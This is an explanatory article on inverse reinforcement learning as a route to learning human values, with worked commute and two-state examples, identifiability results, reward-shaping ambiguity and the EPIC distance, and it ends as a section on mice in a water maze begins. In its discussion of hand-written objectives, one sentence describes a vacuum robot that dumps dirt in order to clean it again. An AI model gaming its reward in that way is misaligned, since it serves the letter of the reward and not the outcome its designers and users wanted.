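# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn values, and its limits when true preferences cannot be checked

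## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to do, and what could show that it worked

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person. IRL uses the agent's observed behaviour and a model of how it chooses to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is for the agent. This reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program starts with a reward function and learns to collect as much reward as it can.

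*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that range from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter aerobatics, for which engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. Some researchers have also proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn what people value. Anyone can see whether a helicopter completes its loop, but it is much less clear what would show that a set of numbers captures what a person cares about.

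### A commute, forwards and backwards

IRL usually describes behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For example, each morning Ana can cycle to work or wait at the bus stop outside her door. The states are at the stop, halfway to work on the bicycle, and at work. The actions are cycling and waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. Cycling always gets her to work in two ten-minute steps, while each ten-minute step at the stop carries a 40% chance that a bus comes and gets her to work by the end of that step. The reward function assigns 10 for arriving and −1 for each step of pedalling. A discount factor, here 0.9, shrinks a reward by a tenth for every step of delay.

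A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always wait for the bus". The value function gives the expected discounted sum of future reward from a given state under a given policy. From Ana's front door, cycling has the value −1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 7.1. Let V be the value of waiting for the bus. Ana has a 40% chance of getting a reward of 10 immediately, and otherwise she is at the same stop one step later, so V = 4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 8.7. Waiting is therefore better than cycling. Reinforcement learning goes in this direction, from a reward to a policy.

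An observer who doesn't know Ana's reward function sees her at the stop every morning, and knows the distance to work and how often buses come. If Ana cared only about arriving, cycling would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her, more than the 8.7 for the bus, and she would cycle. So, if she chooses well, either she dislikes pedalling or she likes something about the bus. If the observer can rule out the second explanation, each step on the bicycle must lower her reward by at least 0.16, on a scale where arriving is worth 10. The observer can't determine the exact amount, because Ana would also take the bus if the penalty were larger.

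Arora and Doshi likewise define the general problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and the actions the agent took in them), given an MDP without its reward function. Anyone applying this definition must first decide what the states and actions are. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal posted online, objects that the usual algorithms don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. Doing so is trivial for a commute but not for a person's whole life.

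### Where the problem came from, and its appeal for alignment

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. Russell's interest was partly scientific, as he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offers three methods for picking one. The abstract gives two uses for this work, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran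 and Amir drew the same distinction in 2007, between learning the reward for its own sake and learning it only as a step towards a policy as good as the expert's. The second aim can be met without the first, because a learner can copy an expert well with a mistaken theory of what the expert wants.

The first aim is clearly useful for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Russell argued in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that the most likely source of trouble from advanced AI is machines with objectives imperfectly aligned with our own. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, said that the mathematics of AI starts from an objective given from outside. In his view, this assumption had "put blinders on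 the field" about the importance of getting the objective right.

Writing the objective by hand goes wrong even in small tasks. In a stock example, a vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Arora and Doshi describe a car joining a motorway. A designer might give it +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic, but this leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and every such addition has to be tuned against the rest. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, add that people may be unable to discover their own reward function by introspection. If a simple rule is inadequate even for merging into traffic, trying to write down human values as a whole seems very unlikely to succeed.

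Records of behaviour, on the other hand, are plentiful. People leave them nearly everywhere, and public datasets include recorded trajectories of cars on entry ramps. Ordinary life also suggests that preferences can be inferred from behaviour. According to the summary of a research grant to Russell, reproduced in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), people routinely infer one another's preferences and use them to help each other. The project aimed to give AI systems a similar ability. *Value Learning*, a collection of posts, uses the name "ambitious value learning" for the boldest version of the idea, in which the AI is given the correct utility function, a complete scoring of outcomes, and so avoids catastrophe.

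Russell argued for inferring a reward rather than copying behaviour because a reward function can still apply after a change in the environment makes a policy useless. If the bus company moves the stop, Ana's assistant can no longer rely on "wait outside the front door", but it can still work out what to look for from "wants to arrive, dislikes pedalling". Hadfield-Menell similarly described IRL as behaviour modelling with a built-in assumption that the agent is accomplishing a goal, and that assumption shapes how the model generalises to new environments. The case for IRL as value learning depends on that generalisation. An AI system would need the inferred reward most in situations where nobody has demonstrated what to do, so it would have no demonstration to check the reward against.

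### Four kinds of ground truth

From here on, "ground truth" means evidence of the subject's reward or preferences that is independent of the behaviour used to infer them. Independence is essential because any reward function fitted to Ana's mornings will match what she did on those mornings, and that match is only weak evidence that the function is hers.

The clearest ground truth is a reward written in code. A programmer builds a simulated commuter with the rewards set to the 10 and the −1, records how it acts, and gives the record to an algorithm. The programmer then compares the reward the algorithm infers with the original. Gleave and colleagues note that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Even in a benchmark, the "true" reward may be a substitute that the benchmark's creators trained on a large body of human data and treat as correct.

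An experimenter can also set an incentive for a living subject, for instance by letting a thirsty animal drink at only one place in a maze. She knows the payoff she arranged, but not whether the animal cares about anything else. It may also like to explore or to stay close to the walls. If the inferred reward gives some weight to being near walls, she cannot tell from the set-up alone whether the algorithm has made an error or found a real preference.

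Where nobody set the incentive, biology or choice trials may still provide independent evidence. A physiologist might record which neurons respond to food, or an experimenter might run a separate trial in which the subject picks directly between two options. A preference inferred from choices among available options is called a revealed preference. Such evidence is useful because it can contradict an inferred reward, but it also needs interpretation. A neuron that fires near food might track a smell, a movement or a reward. A choice trial provides more behaviour, which is evidence of preference only if the subject tends to choose what it prefers.

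The last kind of evidence is the subject's own considered answer. One can ask Ana whether, having thought about it, she really wants what the inferred reward implies. She needs to think first because people err, and an offhand reply may be no better a guide than an offhand act. This is the most relevant of the four kinds of evidence for value learning, but people don't yet have considered answers to some questions. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an example in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Suppose people could run as software and copy themselves. An egalitarian who gives every person one vote would then let somebody with millions of copies decide every election. That seems bad, but Shah thought our current values probably recommend it, and that we have not thought the matter through.

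Gleave and colleagues suggest that without any of these, one can at least compare the reward functions that different techniques produce. They argue that a larger cluster of similar answers is more likely to be correct. This is weak evidence, because techniques that share a false assumption about how people choose may well produce the same wrong answer.

### Three tests of success

One way to test an inferred reward is to check whether it predicts new behaviour. The researcher withholds some trajectories, infers a reward from the rest, and checks whether an agent with that reward would have acted as the subject did in the withheld trajectories. Because the test requires more behaviour but no knowledge of the subject's true reward, it can be used for nearly any subject.

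It could also match the true reward. Here some care is needed about what a match is. Doubling every number in Ana's reward function would leave her at the bus stop, so Arora and Doshi reject a direct comparison of the numbers. Conversely, two reward functions may agree almost everywhere and still produce very different behaviour because of a few states where they differ. They prefer to measure

‖V^π − V^π̂‖,

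where π is the subject's actual policy, π̂ is the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct, and the true reward supplies the values of both. Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions themselves. Their measure, called EPIC, first removes differences that can never affect which policy is best, and then checks how closely the remainders correlate. The field has not settled on a standard. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning? (2023)* reports no commonly agreed way to measure the distance between a set of estimated rewards and the true set. Whatever the measure, someone must have the true reward in hand to apply it.

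Value learning also has to pass a third test, which is whether the subject wants the outcome when a capable system optimises the inferred reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a version of this test in which an agent acts for a human in a series of tasks. The agent's score is the number of tasks on which it surprises the human by doing worse than the human would have done. This score is meaningful only if someone can recognise a bad outcome.

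Passing the first test does not imply passing the others. For example, Ana might also have the option of a taxi, and like the bus best, then the bicycle, then the taxi, which makes her sick. A system watches her for a hundred mornings and concludes that she ranks the bus first, the taxi second and the bicycle last. The bus runs every morning, so both rankings predict that she will take it, and the system is right every time. Watching her on more mornings with a bus would not expose the mistake, but watching her on a morning without one might. If the system is later put in charge of her travel and the bus drivers go on strike, it will order a taxi. Gleave and colleagues give the same example with three abstract states.

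A method can also pass only one of the second and third tests. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their method yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the method may never recover that reward. The result is therefore more useful for training a skilled driver than for learning what a driver values.

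In the other direction there is a partial guarantee. For a finite MDP, Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising a reward at EPIC distance D from the true reward R loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

in expected return, where γ is the discount factor and K is larger when the comparison of the two rewards poorly covers the situations that the resulting policies reach. The bound applies even if the environment changes, but it can be loose: at γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies it by a hundred. It also presupposes that the optimiser finds the best policy and that R is still the right thing to optimise. Shah doubted the latter for the long run. By the time the world had changed a great deal, he expected an inferred value function to be "weirdly wrong in strange ways that we can't predict".

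Recent work on language models offers a less hypothetical case of the gap between prediction and outcome. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the alignment of such models as a form of IRL, in which developers build a reward model, a learned function that predicts which outcomes a person would judge better, from human data. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward from demonstration answers alone, one for adult readers and one for children, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. On prompts they had held back, the reward separated the demonstrations from another model's answers with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. (The AUC is the chance that a random demonstration outscores a random other answer, so 0.5 is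 guessing.)

They then had the second model write sixteen answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest inferred reward. The chosen answer beat a random alternative from the same sixteen in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults it won 54.1%, with a 95% interval of 48.8 to 59.3, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Wiliński and colleagues think the sixteen answers were probably too alike for selection to help much. They also point out that telling an expert's answer from a model's is a different task from ranking several answers by the same model. Training a smaller model on an inferred reward worked better. After ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, this training raised its win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all these comparisons, and GPT-5.1 had written the demonstrations, so the results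 don't show what the adults and children themselves would have preferred.

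## A simulated agent whose reward is known

A program is the easiest subject for IRL because its programmer can look up the reward. Suppose a program has two states, A and B. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other state, and both actions always work. Its reward depends only on its current state, and its discount factor is 0.9. The programmer sets R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 2.44, a value chosen so that a later probability comes to 90%. An observer who knows everything except those two rewards tries to work them out from the program's choices.

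How close the observer can get to the agent's true reward function depends on identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function or only a set of them. For this simulated agent, the answer depends heavily on whether it ever makes a mistake.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Suppose first that the program always makes the best choice, so it goes to B and stays there. In B it collects R(B) at every step, which is worth 10 × R(B) at this discount. From A it collects R(A) once and then goes to B, which is worth R(A) + 9 × R(B). Going to B is the best choice only if 10 × R(B) is at least R(A) + 9 × R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer will learn nothing more from this program, however long they watch. A reward of 0.01 in B fits the program's behavior as well as 2.44 does. So does a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy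 is then equally good.

Ng and Russell proved the general version for finite MDPs. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form: a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π holds the transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a holds them when it takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value function of π. The inequality compares taking π's action for one step with taking a instead, then following π in both cases. It requires π's action to lead to states at least as valuable as those a leads to. Oh derives the inequality in a few lines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels and only the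 value of the next state remains.

These inequalities are all linear in R, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides, and zero always lies in it. To pick one point from the region, Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible. Their linear program maximises

Σ_s min_{a≠π(s)} [P_π(s) − P_a(s)]V^π − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities and to a limit R_max on the size of any reward. The first term adds up, over all states, the margin between the chosen action and the next best one. The second term penalises rewards other than zero, with a weight λ that the observer sets, and so favours simple explanations.

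In the two-state example, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in each state. With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the solution is a reward of −1 for A and 1 for B. With λ above 2, both rewards are zero. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's choice of λ. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents its selection rules as heuristics. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

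### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng set an easier target, which is behaviour as good as the expert's. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a driver, the features might include being in the middle lane or having just hit another car. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)]

gives the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects. Two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are, so a learner can do as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

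In the two-state example, the features are "in A" and "in B". The flawless program starts in A, spends one step there and the rest in B, so its feature expectations are (1, 9).

1. Start with any policy. "Always stay" has feature expectations (10, 0).
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Here they are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 12.7.
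3. Stop if the margin is smaller than a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2. The best policy here is to go to B and stay. Its feature expectations are (1, 9), the same as the expert's, so the next margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

The learned behaviour is perfect, but the inferred gap between B and A is 1.41 instead of 2.44. It would have been 1.41 for any true gap above zero. Abbeel and Ng prove that a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's comes within ε of the expert's total reward, provided that the true weights add up to no more than 1 in absolute size. They also bound the data needed. With k features, m demonstrations are enough to achieve this with probability 1 − δ if

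m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

About 1,750 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of losing at most 1 unit of reward when there are two features, the discount factor is 0.9 and the total reward can't exceed 10.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on simulated grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, in which each move had a 30% chance of failing. They drew the true reward weights at random, and each region had a 90% chance of having no reward. Because they knew these weights, they could compute how much true reward the learned policy collected as a fraction of the expert's. This measured the policy's behaviour, which was also what their proof was about.

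### Mistakes that carry information

A flawless agent reveals only which state it ranks higher. An imperfect one can reveal more, if the observer knows how its mistakes arise, because it will make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value times a rationality parameter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain this rule from a model called entropy regularisation. At every step the agent receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its action is. Its best policy is then

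π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing optimally. The rationality parameter is 1/λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the single best action.

Now let the programmer set this parameter to 1. The program picks the B-bound action (moving from A, or staying in B) 90% of the time in both states. Because A and B offer the same options for the next step, being in B is worth exactly R(B) − R(A) more than being in A, and one step of discounting reduces this to 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)). Under the Boltzmann rule, this difference in value is the logarithm of the odds, so

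ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.197 = 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)),

and the gap is 2.44. Zero everywhere no longer fits, since it would make the two actions equally likely.

The observer still can't find the additive constant, because rewards of 10 and 12.44 produce the same choices as 0 and 2.44. An observer who doesn't know the rationality parameter can't find the scale either, because a gap of 1.22 with a parameter of 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 2.44 with a parameter of 1. A programmer can look up the simulated agent's parameter, but nobody can look up a person's, and a person's mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann rule.

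Real data are finite, so the observer also needs a way to express uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior probability for each reward function and update it on the observed choices. For choices a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …, the updated probability is

P(R | choices) ∝ exp(α Σ_i Q\*(s_i, a_i, R)) × P(R),

where α is the rationality parameter and Q\* is the value of an action when the agent makes no further mistakes. That assumption differs slightly from entropy regularisation, but in the two-state example both give the same odds. Suppose the observer starts with a flat prior and sees a hundred choices, ninety of them towards B. The gap then has a 95% probability of lying between about 1.8 and 3.3. After ten thousand choices in the same proportion, the range narrows to between 2.37 and 2.51. The range for the additive constant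 doesn't narrow at all, however much data comes in, so whatever the observer believes about it at the end they also believed at the start.

The prior also makes some hidden assumptions visible. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Laplacian prior (sharply peaked at zero) if most states probably carry little reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals. They prove that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the penalty λ in the linear program acts as a belief about which rewards are likely. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that an observer who only wants to act well does best by following the optimal policy for the average reward under the updated probabilities.

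Computing that average exactly is too hard for most problems, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by sampling. It starts at a random reward function and repeatedly considers a small random change to it. It always accepts a change to a more probable reward, and accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. Working out the optimal policy takes the most computation, so PolicyWalk repeats it only when a change has made the old policy suboptimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler with simpler steps, which scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also handles continuous ones.

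Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One kind of simulated agent learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither agent was Boltzmann-rational, and the algorithm started from a uniform prior although the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution. The method still came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less value. This is good evidence that it tolerates some error in the prior and in the model of the agent, at least when the agent is nearly optimal.

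### Probabilities over whole paths

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because programs that behave differently can have the same feature expectations. In the two-state example, the noisy program has feature expectations of (1.9, 8.1) when it starts in A. So does a program that starts in A and tosses a weighted coin once, then goes to B for ever with probability 0.9 or stays in A for ever with probability 0.1. This second program never switches states after the first step, while the noisy program does so regularly.

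Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by choosing, among all the distributions over paths that match the features, the one with the highest entropy. It adds no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a path, f_ζ counts the features along it, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarding paths are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. When outcomes are random, the exact distribution is generally too hard to compute, and Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

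The algorithm fits the weights by following a gradient, which is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. It computes the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the path, sums the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow each action, and turns these sums into action probabilities. The forward pass applies those probabilities from the starting state onwards to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

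Over ten steps, the two-state program spends nine in B on average. With both weights at zero, the model predicts five visits to each state, so the gradient is −4 for A and +4 for B. The weights move apart until the model also predicts nine visits to B, at −1.10 for A and 1.10 for B. The gap is now 2.20 instead of 2.44, because Ziebart and colleagues add up the rewards along a path without a discount. An observer who assumes the wrong discount will therefore infer the wrong reward, even if they predict all of the agent's behaviour correctly.

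The maximum-entropy model also differs from the Bayesian IRL model when routes branch. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn. If a driver chooses turn by turn, as Ramachandran and Amir assume, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the first result as a defect because they think routes with the same reward should be equally likely. For a simulated driver, we can check the code to see which model is correct.

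In their main test, Ziebart and colleagues studied real drivers, whose true reward could not be looked up in code. They used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips they had held back, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The turn-by-turn model scored 77.3%, and predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%. The differences are significant but modest, and they concern only prediction. The model also put a penalty of 1.4 seconds on every extra stretch of road, on a scale the researchers fixed by setting interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. The GPS records can't show whether a driver would really give up 1.4 seconds to avoid an extra stretch.

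### Two rewards behind one policy

So far the observer has known that the two-state program's reward depends only on the state. If it may depend on the action as well, many more rewards fit. Cao and colleagues describe all of them. Take the observed policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is optimal and v is the value function:

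f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) + v(s),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A simple count shows why there is so much freedom. With two states and two actions the reward consists of four numbers, but the policy provides only two independent probabilities, one for each state. Two numbers remain free, and v supplies them.

The simplest choice is v = 0. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.11 for heading towards B and −2.30 for heading towards A. Adding 2.30 to both gives 2.20 and 0. This reward function rewards every action towards B, whichever state the agent is in, whereas the programmer's rewards being in B. Under both, the agent heads towards B 90% of the time in each state.

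The two rewards differ by what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s′, where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a long run, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.44, shaping turns the programmer's reward into the other reward.

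| Transition | Programmer's reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | +2.20 | 2.20 |
| B to B | 2.44 | −0.24 | 2.20 |
| B to A | 2.44 | −2.44 | 0 |

Ng, Harada and Russell showed, as Cao and colleagues report, that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP, whatever its transitions. This guarantee holds only if the shaped reward stays attached to the transitions in the table. But an observer who has watched only states and actions might just as well record that reward as "2.20 for moving when in A, 2.20 for staying when in B, 0 otherwise".

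Suppose a wiring fault swaps the two actions, so that "stay" changes the state and "move" leaves it unchanged. The original program, once updated to account for the fault, chooses "stay" in A to reach B. A planner that optimises the recorded reward chooses "move" in A and remains there forever. It collects 2.20 at every step under the recorded reward but nothing under the programmer's reward, when it could have had a discounted total of 22. No policy from A does worse by the programmer's reward, yet the recorded reward fitted the original data perfectly.

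Economists have worried about the same problem for decades. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical model of how people behave under one set of regulations will fail when the regulations change, because people will also change how they make decisions.

Some methods try to separate the reward from the shaping term during training. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, using the score g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s). Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, states that this training automatically makes g a reward and h a value function. The two-state example is a counterexample if g can depend on the action. Setting g to the logarithm of the action's probability and h to zero gives the same scores as setting g to the programmer's reward and h to its value function, so no classifier could distinguish the two settings.

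Requiring the reward to depend only on the state helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which unlimited data then determine the reward up to a constant. For every non-constant potential Φ, Φ(s) minus the discounted expectation of Φ(s′) must depend on the action in some state. The two-state example meets this condition because one action leads to A and the other to B. It would fail if both actions led to each state with equal probability, because the program's actions could not then affect its reward. That the reward depends only on the state is still an assumption about the agent, which a programmer can confirm by reading the code but not from the data.

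### What narrows the set

Changing the discount factor will distinguish the two rewards, though more observations of the same program in the same world won't. If the programmer changes it from 0.9 to 0.5, a program with the reward for being in B heads for B only 77% of the time, because it now gives less weight to where it will be next. A program with the reward for B-bound actions still does so 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The swapped wiring would also distinguish the two rewards, since one program would then head for B and the other for A. Either experiment requires editing only one line for a simulated agent, but it is hard to see how anyone could change a person's patience and be sure that their values stayed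 the same.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this with two experts who share a reward but act in different MDPs. Full identification may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL to economists' models of sequential choice, reports a 2022 proof that rewards are certain to transfer if they are learned from environments with linearly independent transition matrices, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This holds even if some ambiguity about the reward remains.

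Amin and Singh study a flawless agent whose environment the observer can redesign. They ignore the constant and the scale of the reward, since neither affects the agent's behaviour in any environment, and rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Every reward with R(B) above R(A) then becomes (0, 1), so anyone watching the flawless two-state program can already identify its reward, unless that reward is constant. No experiment can exclude a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might do anything, and Amin and Singh allow an algorithm to ignore that possibility.

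A third state, C, brings back an ambiguity that does matter. If the program goes to B and stays there, the observer learns that B is best, but C might be nearly as good as B or as bad as A. If C lies somewhere between them, the observer can build a world in which the program must choose between C forever and a lottery that leads to B forever with probability p and otherwise to A forever. On the 0-to-1 scale, the program will take the lottery whenever p is greater than R(C). The observer tries p = 1/2 first, then 1/4 or 3/4 in a new world, depending on what the program chose. Each world halves the range in which R(C) could lie, so ten worlds locate it to within a thousandth.

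This halving helps explain why Amin and Singh can prove that an observer who is free to choose any transitions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments. An observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments will do worse, but Amin and Singh show that a greedy rule, which always tries the environment expected to be most informative next, comes close to the best possible use of the list. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which studies an agent that must avoid surprising a human, also relies on a variety of tasks to resolve the ambiguity. It points out that the ambiguity remains in a single environment even if the human actively teaches the agent.

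How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on what the reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) classify each source of data by the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same. They then check whether any of these changes would harm a given use of the reward. If none would, the data are good enough for that use. The noisy program's choices are good enough for planning in its own two-state world, where going to B is best under both candidate rewards, but not for planning after the wiring fault.

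Several results from 2025 and 2026 extend the theory without changing this conclusion. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy that changes over time, and narrows them down by assuming that the reward is sparse or has low rank. Such assumptions are reasonable in many applications, but simplicity doesn't always single out one reward. In the two-state example, the two rival rewards each have two zeros when written as tables of states and actions, so sparsity can't decide between them.

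*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result of Cao and colleagues to very general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment with a fixed starting distribution, even perfect data cannot rule out potential shaping or arbitrary changes to the reward in situations the optimal agent has no chance of reaching. The second ambiguity is serious for value learning, which relies on the inferred reward in new situations.

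*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a version of the problem for games. The observer sees one player's policy and the other's best response to it, and tries to infer the second player's reward. The observer cannot recover this reward exactly from a single pair of policies whenever the linear equations that connect the response to the reward have no unique solution. The paper therefore pursues the weaker goal of finding a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, but shows that a single fixed pair may not be enough even for that.

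### Scoring an inference against the code

An observer who knows the true reward can measure the error in an inferred one, but the result depends on the measure used. Ramachandran and Amir used the straight-line distance between the two lists of rewards. By that measure, a guess of (10, 12.44) for the two-state program is 14.1 away from the truth, even though it can never lead to different behaviour. A guess of (1.3, 1.2) is only 1.8 away, but a planner that follows it will leave B and settle in A. Rescaling both lists as Amin and Singh do corrects this. The first guess is then at distance 0, and the second, which has the order reversed, is at distance 1.41, the maximum for a rescaled pair. But their rescaling applies to rewards of states, so it can't be used to show that two rewards that differ only by shaping are equivalent.

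Another measure is the value a planner loses by following the inferred reward instead of the true one. This is closer to what matters in practice, but it is specific to one environment. A planner that follows the reward for B-bound actions loses no value in the original world but loses 22 after the wiring fault.

EPIC, the measure by Gleave and colleagues, ignores constants, scale and shaping. It first puts each reward into a standard form,

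C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and U is an action, all drawn at random from distributions fixed in advance. Shaping a reward doesn't alter its standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

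With uniform random draws, the standard form of the programmer's reward is 1.10 for every transition into B and −1.10 for every transition into A. The standard form of the reward recorded on actions is 1.10 for moving in A or staying in B, and −1.10 for staying in A or moving in B. If the collection contains only transitions possible in the original world, the two standard forms are equal, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. If it contains only transitions possible after the wiring fault, ρ is −1 and the distance is 1. If it contains every combination of state, action and next state equally often, possible or not, the distance is 0.71.

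So an observer who draws the collection from the program's history would give a perfect score to the reward that later traps a planner in A. The programmer can avoid this mistake by including transitions the program has never made, since the code assigns a reward to those too.

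## Mice and language models whose rewards were set by experimenters

Researchers cannot read a mouse's rewards from code, but several groups have applied IRL to the same recordings of thirsty mice in a maze where water was at one known place. We can therefore ask how much of what IRL infers we can check against a single known reward.

### A maze with one water port

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, built a maze that branches like a tree. The entrance leads to a T-junction whose arms each lead to another T-junction, and so on through six levels of junctions to 64 dead ends. The 63 junctions and 64 dead ends make up the maze's 127 places, or nodes. One dead end has a water port, which releases a drop when a mouse pokes it and then gives nothing for 90 seconds.

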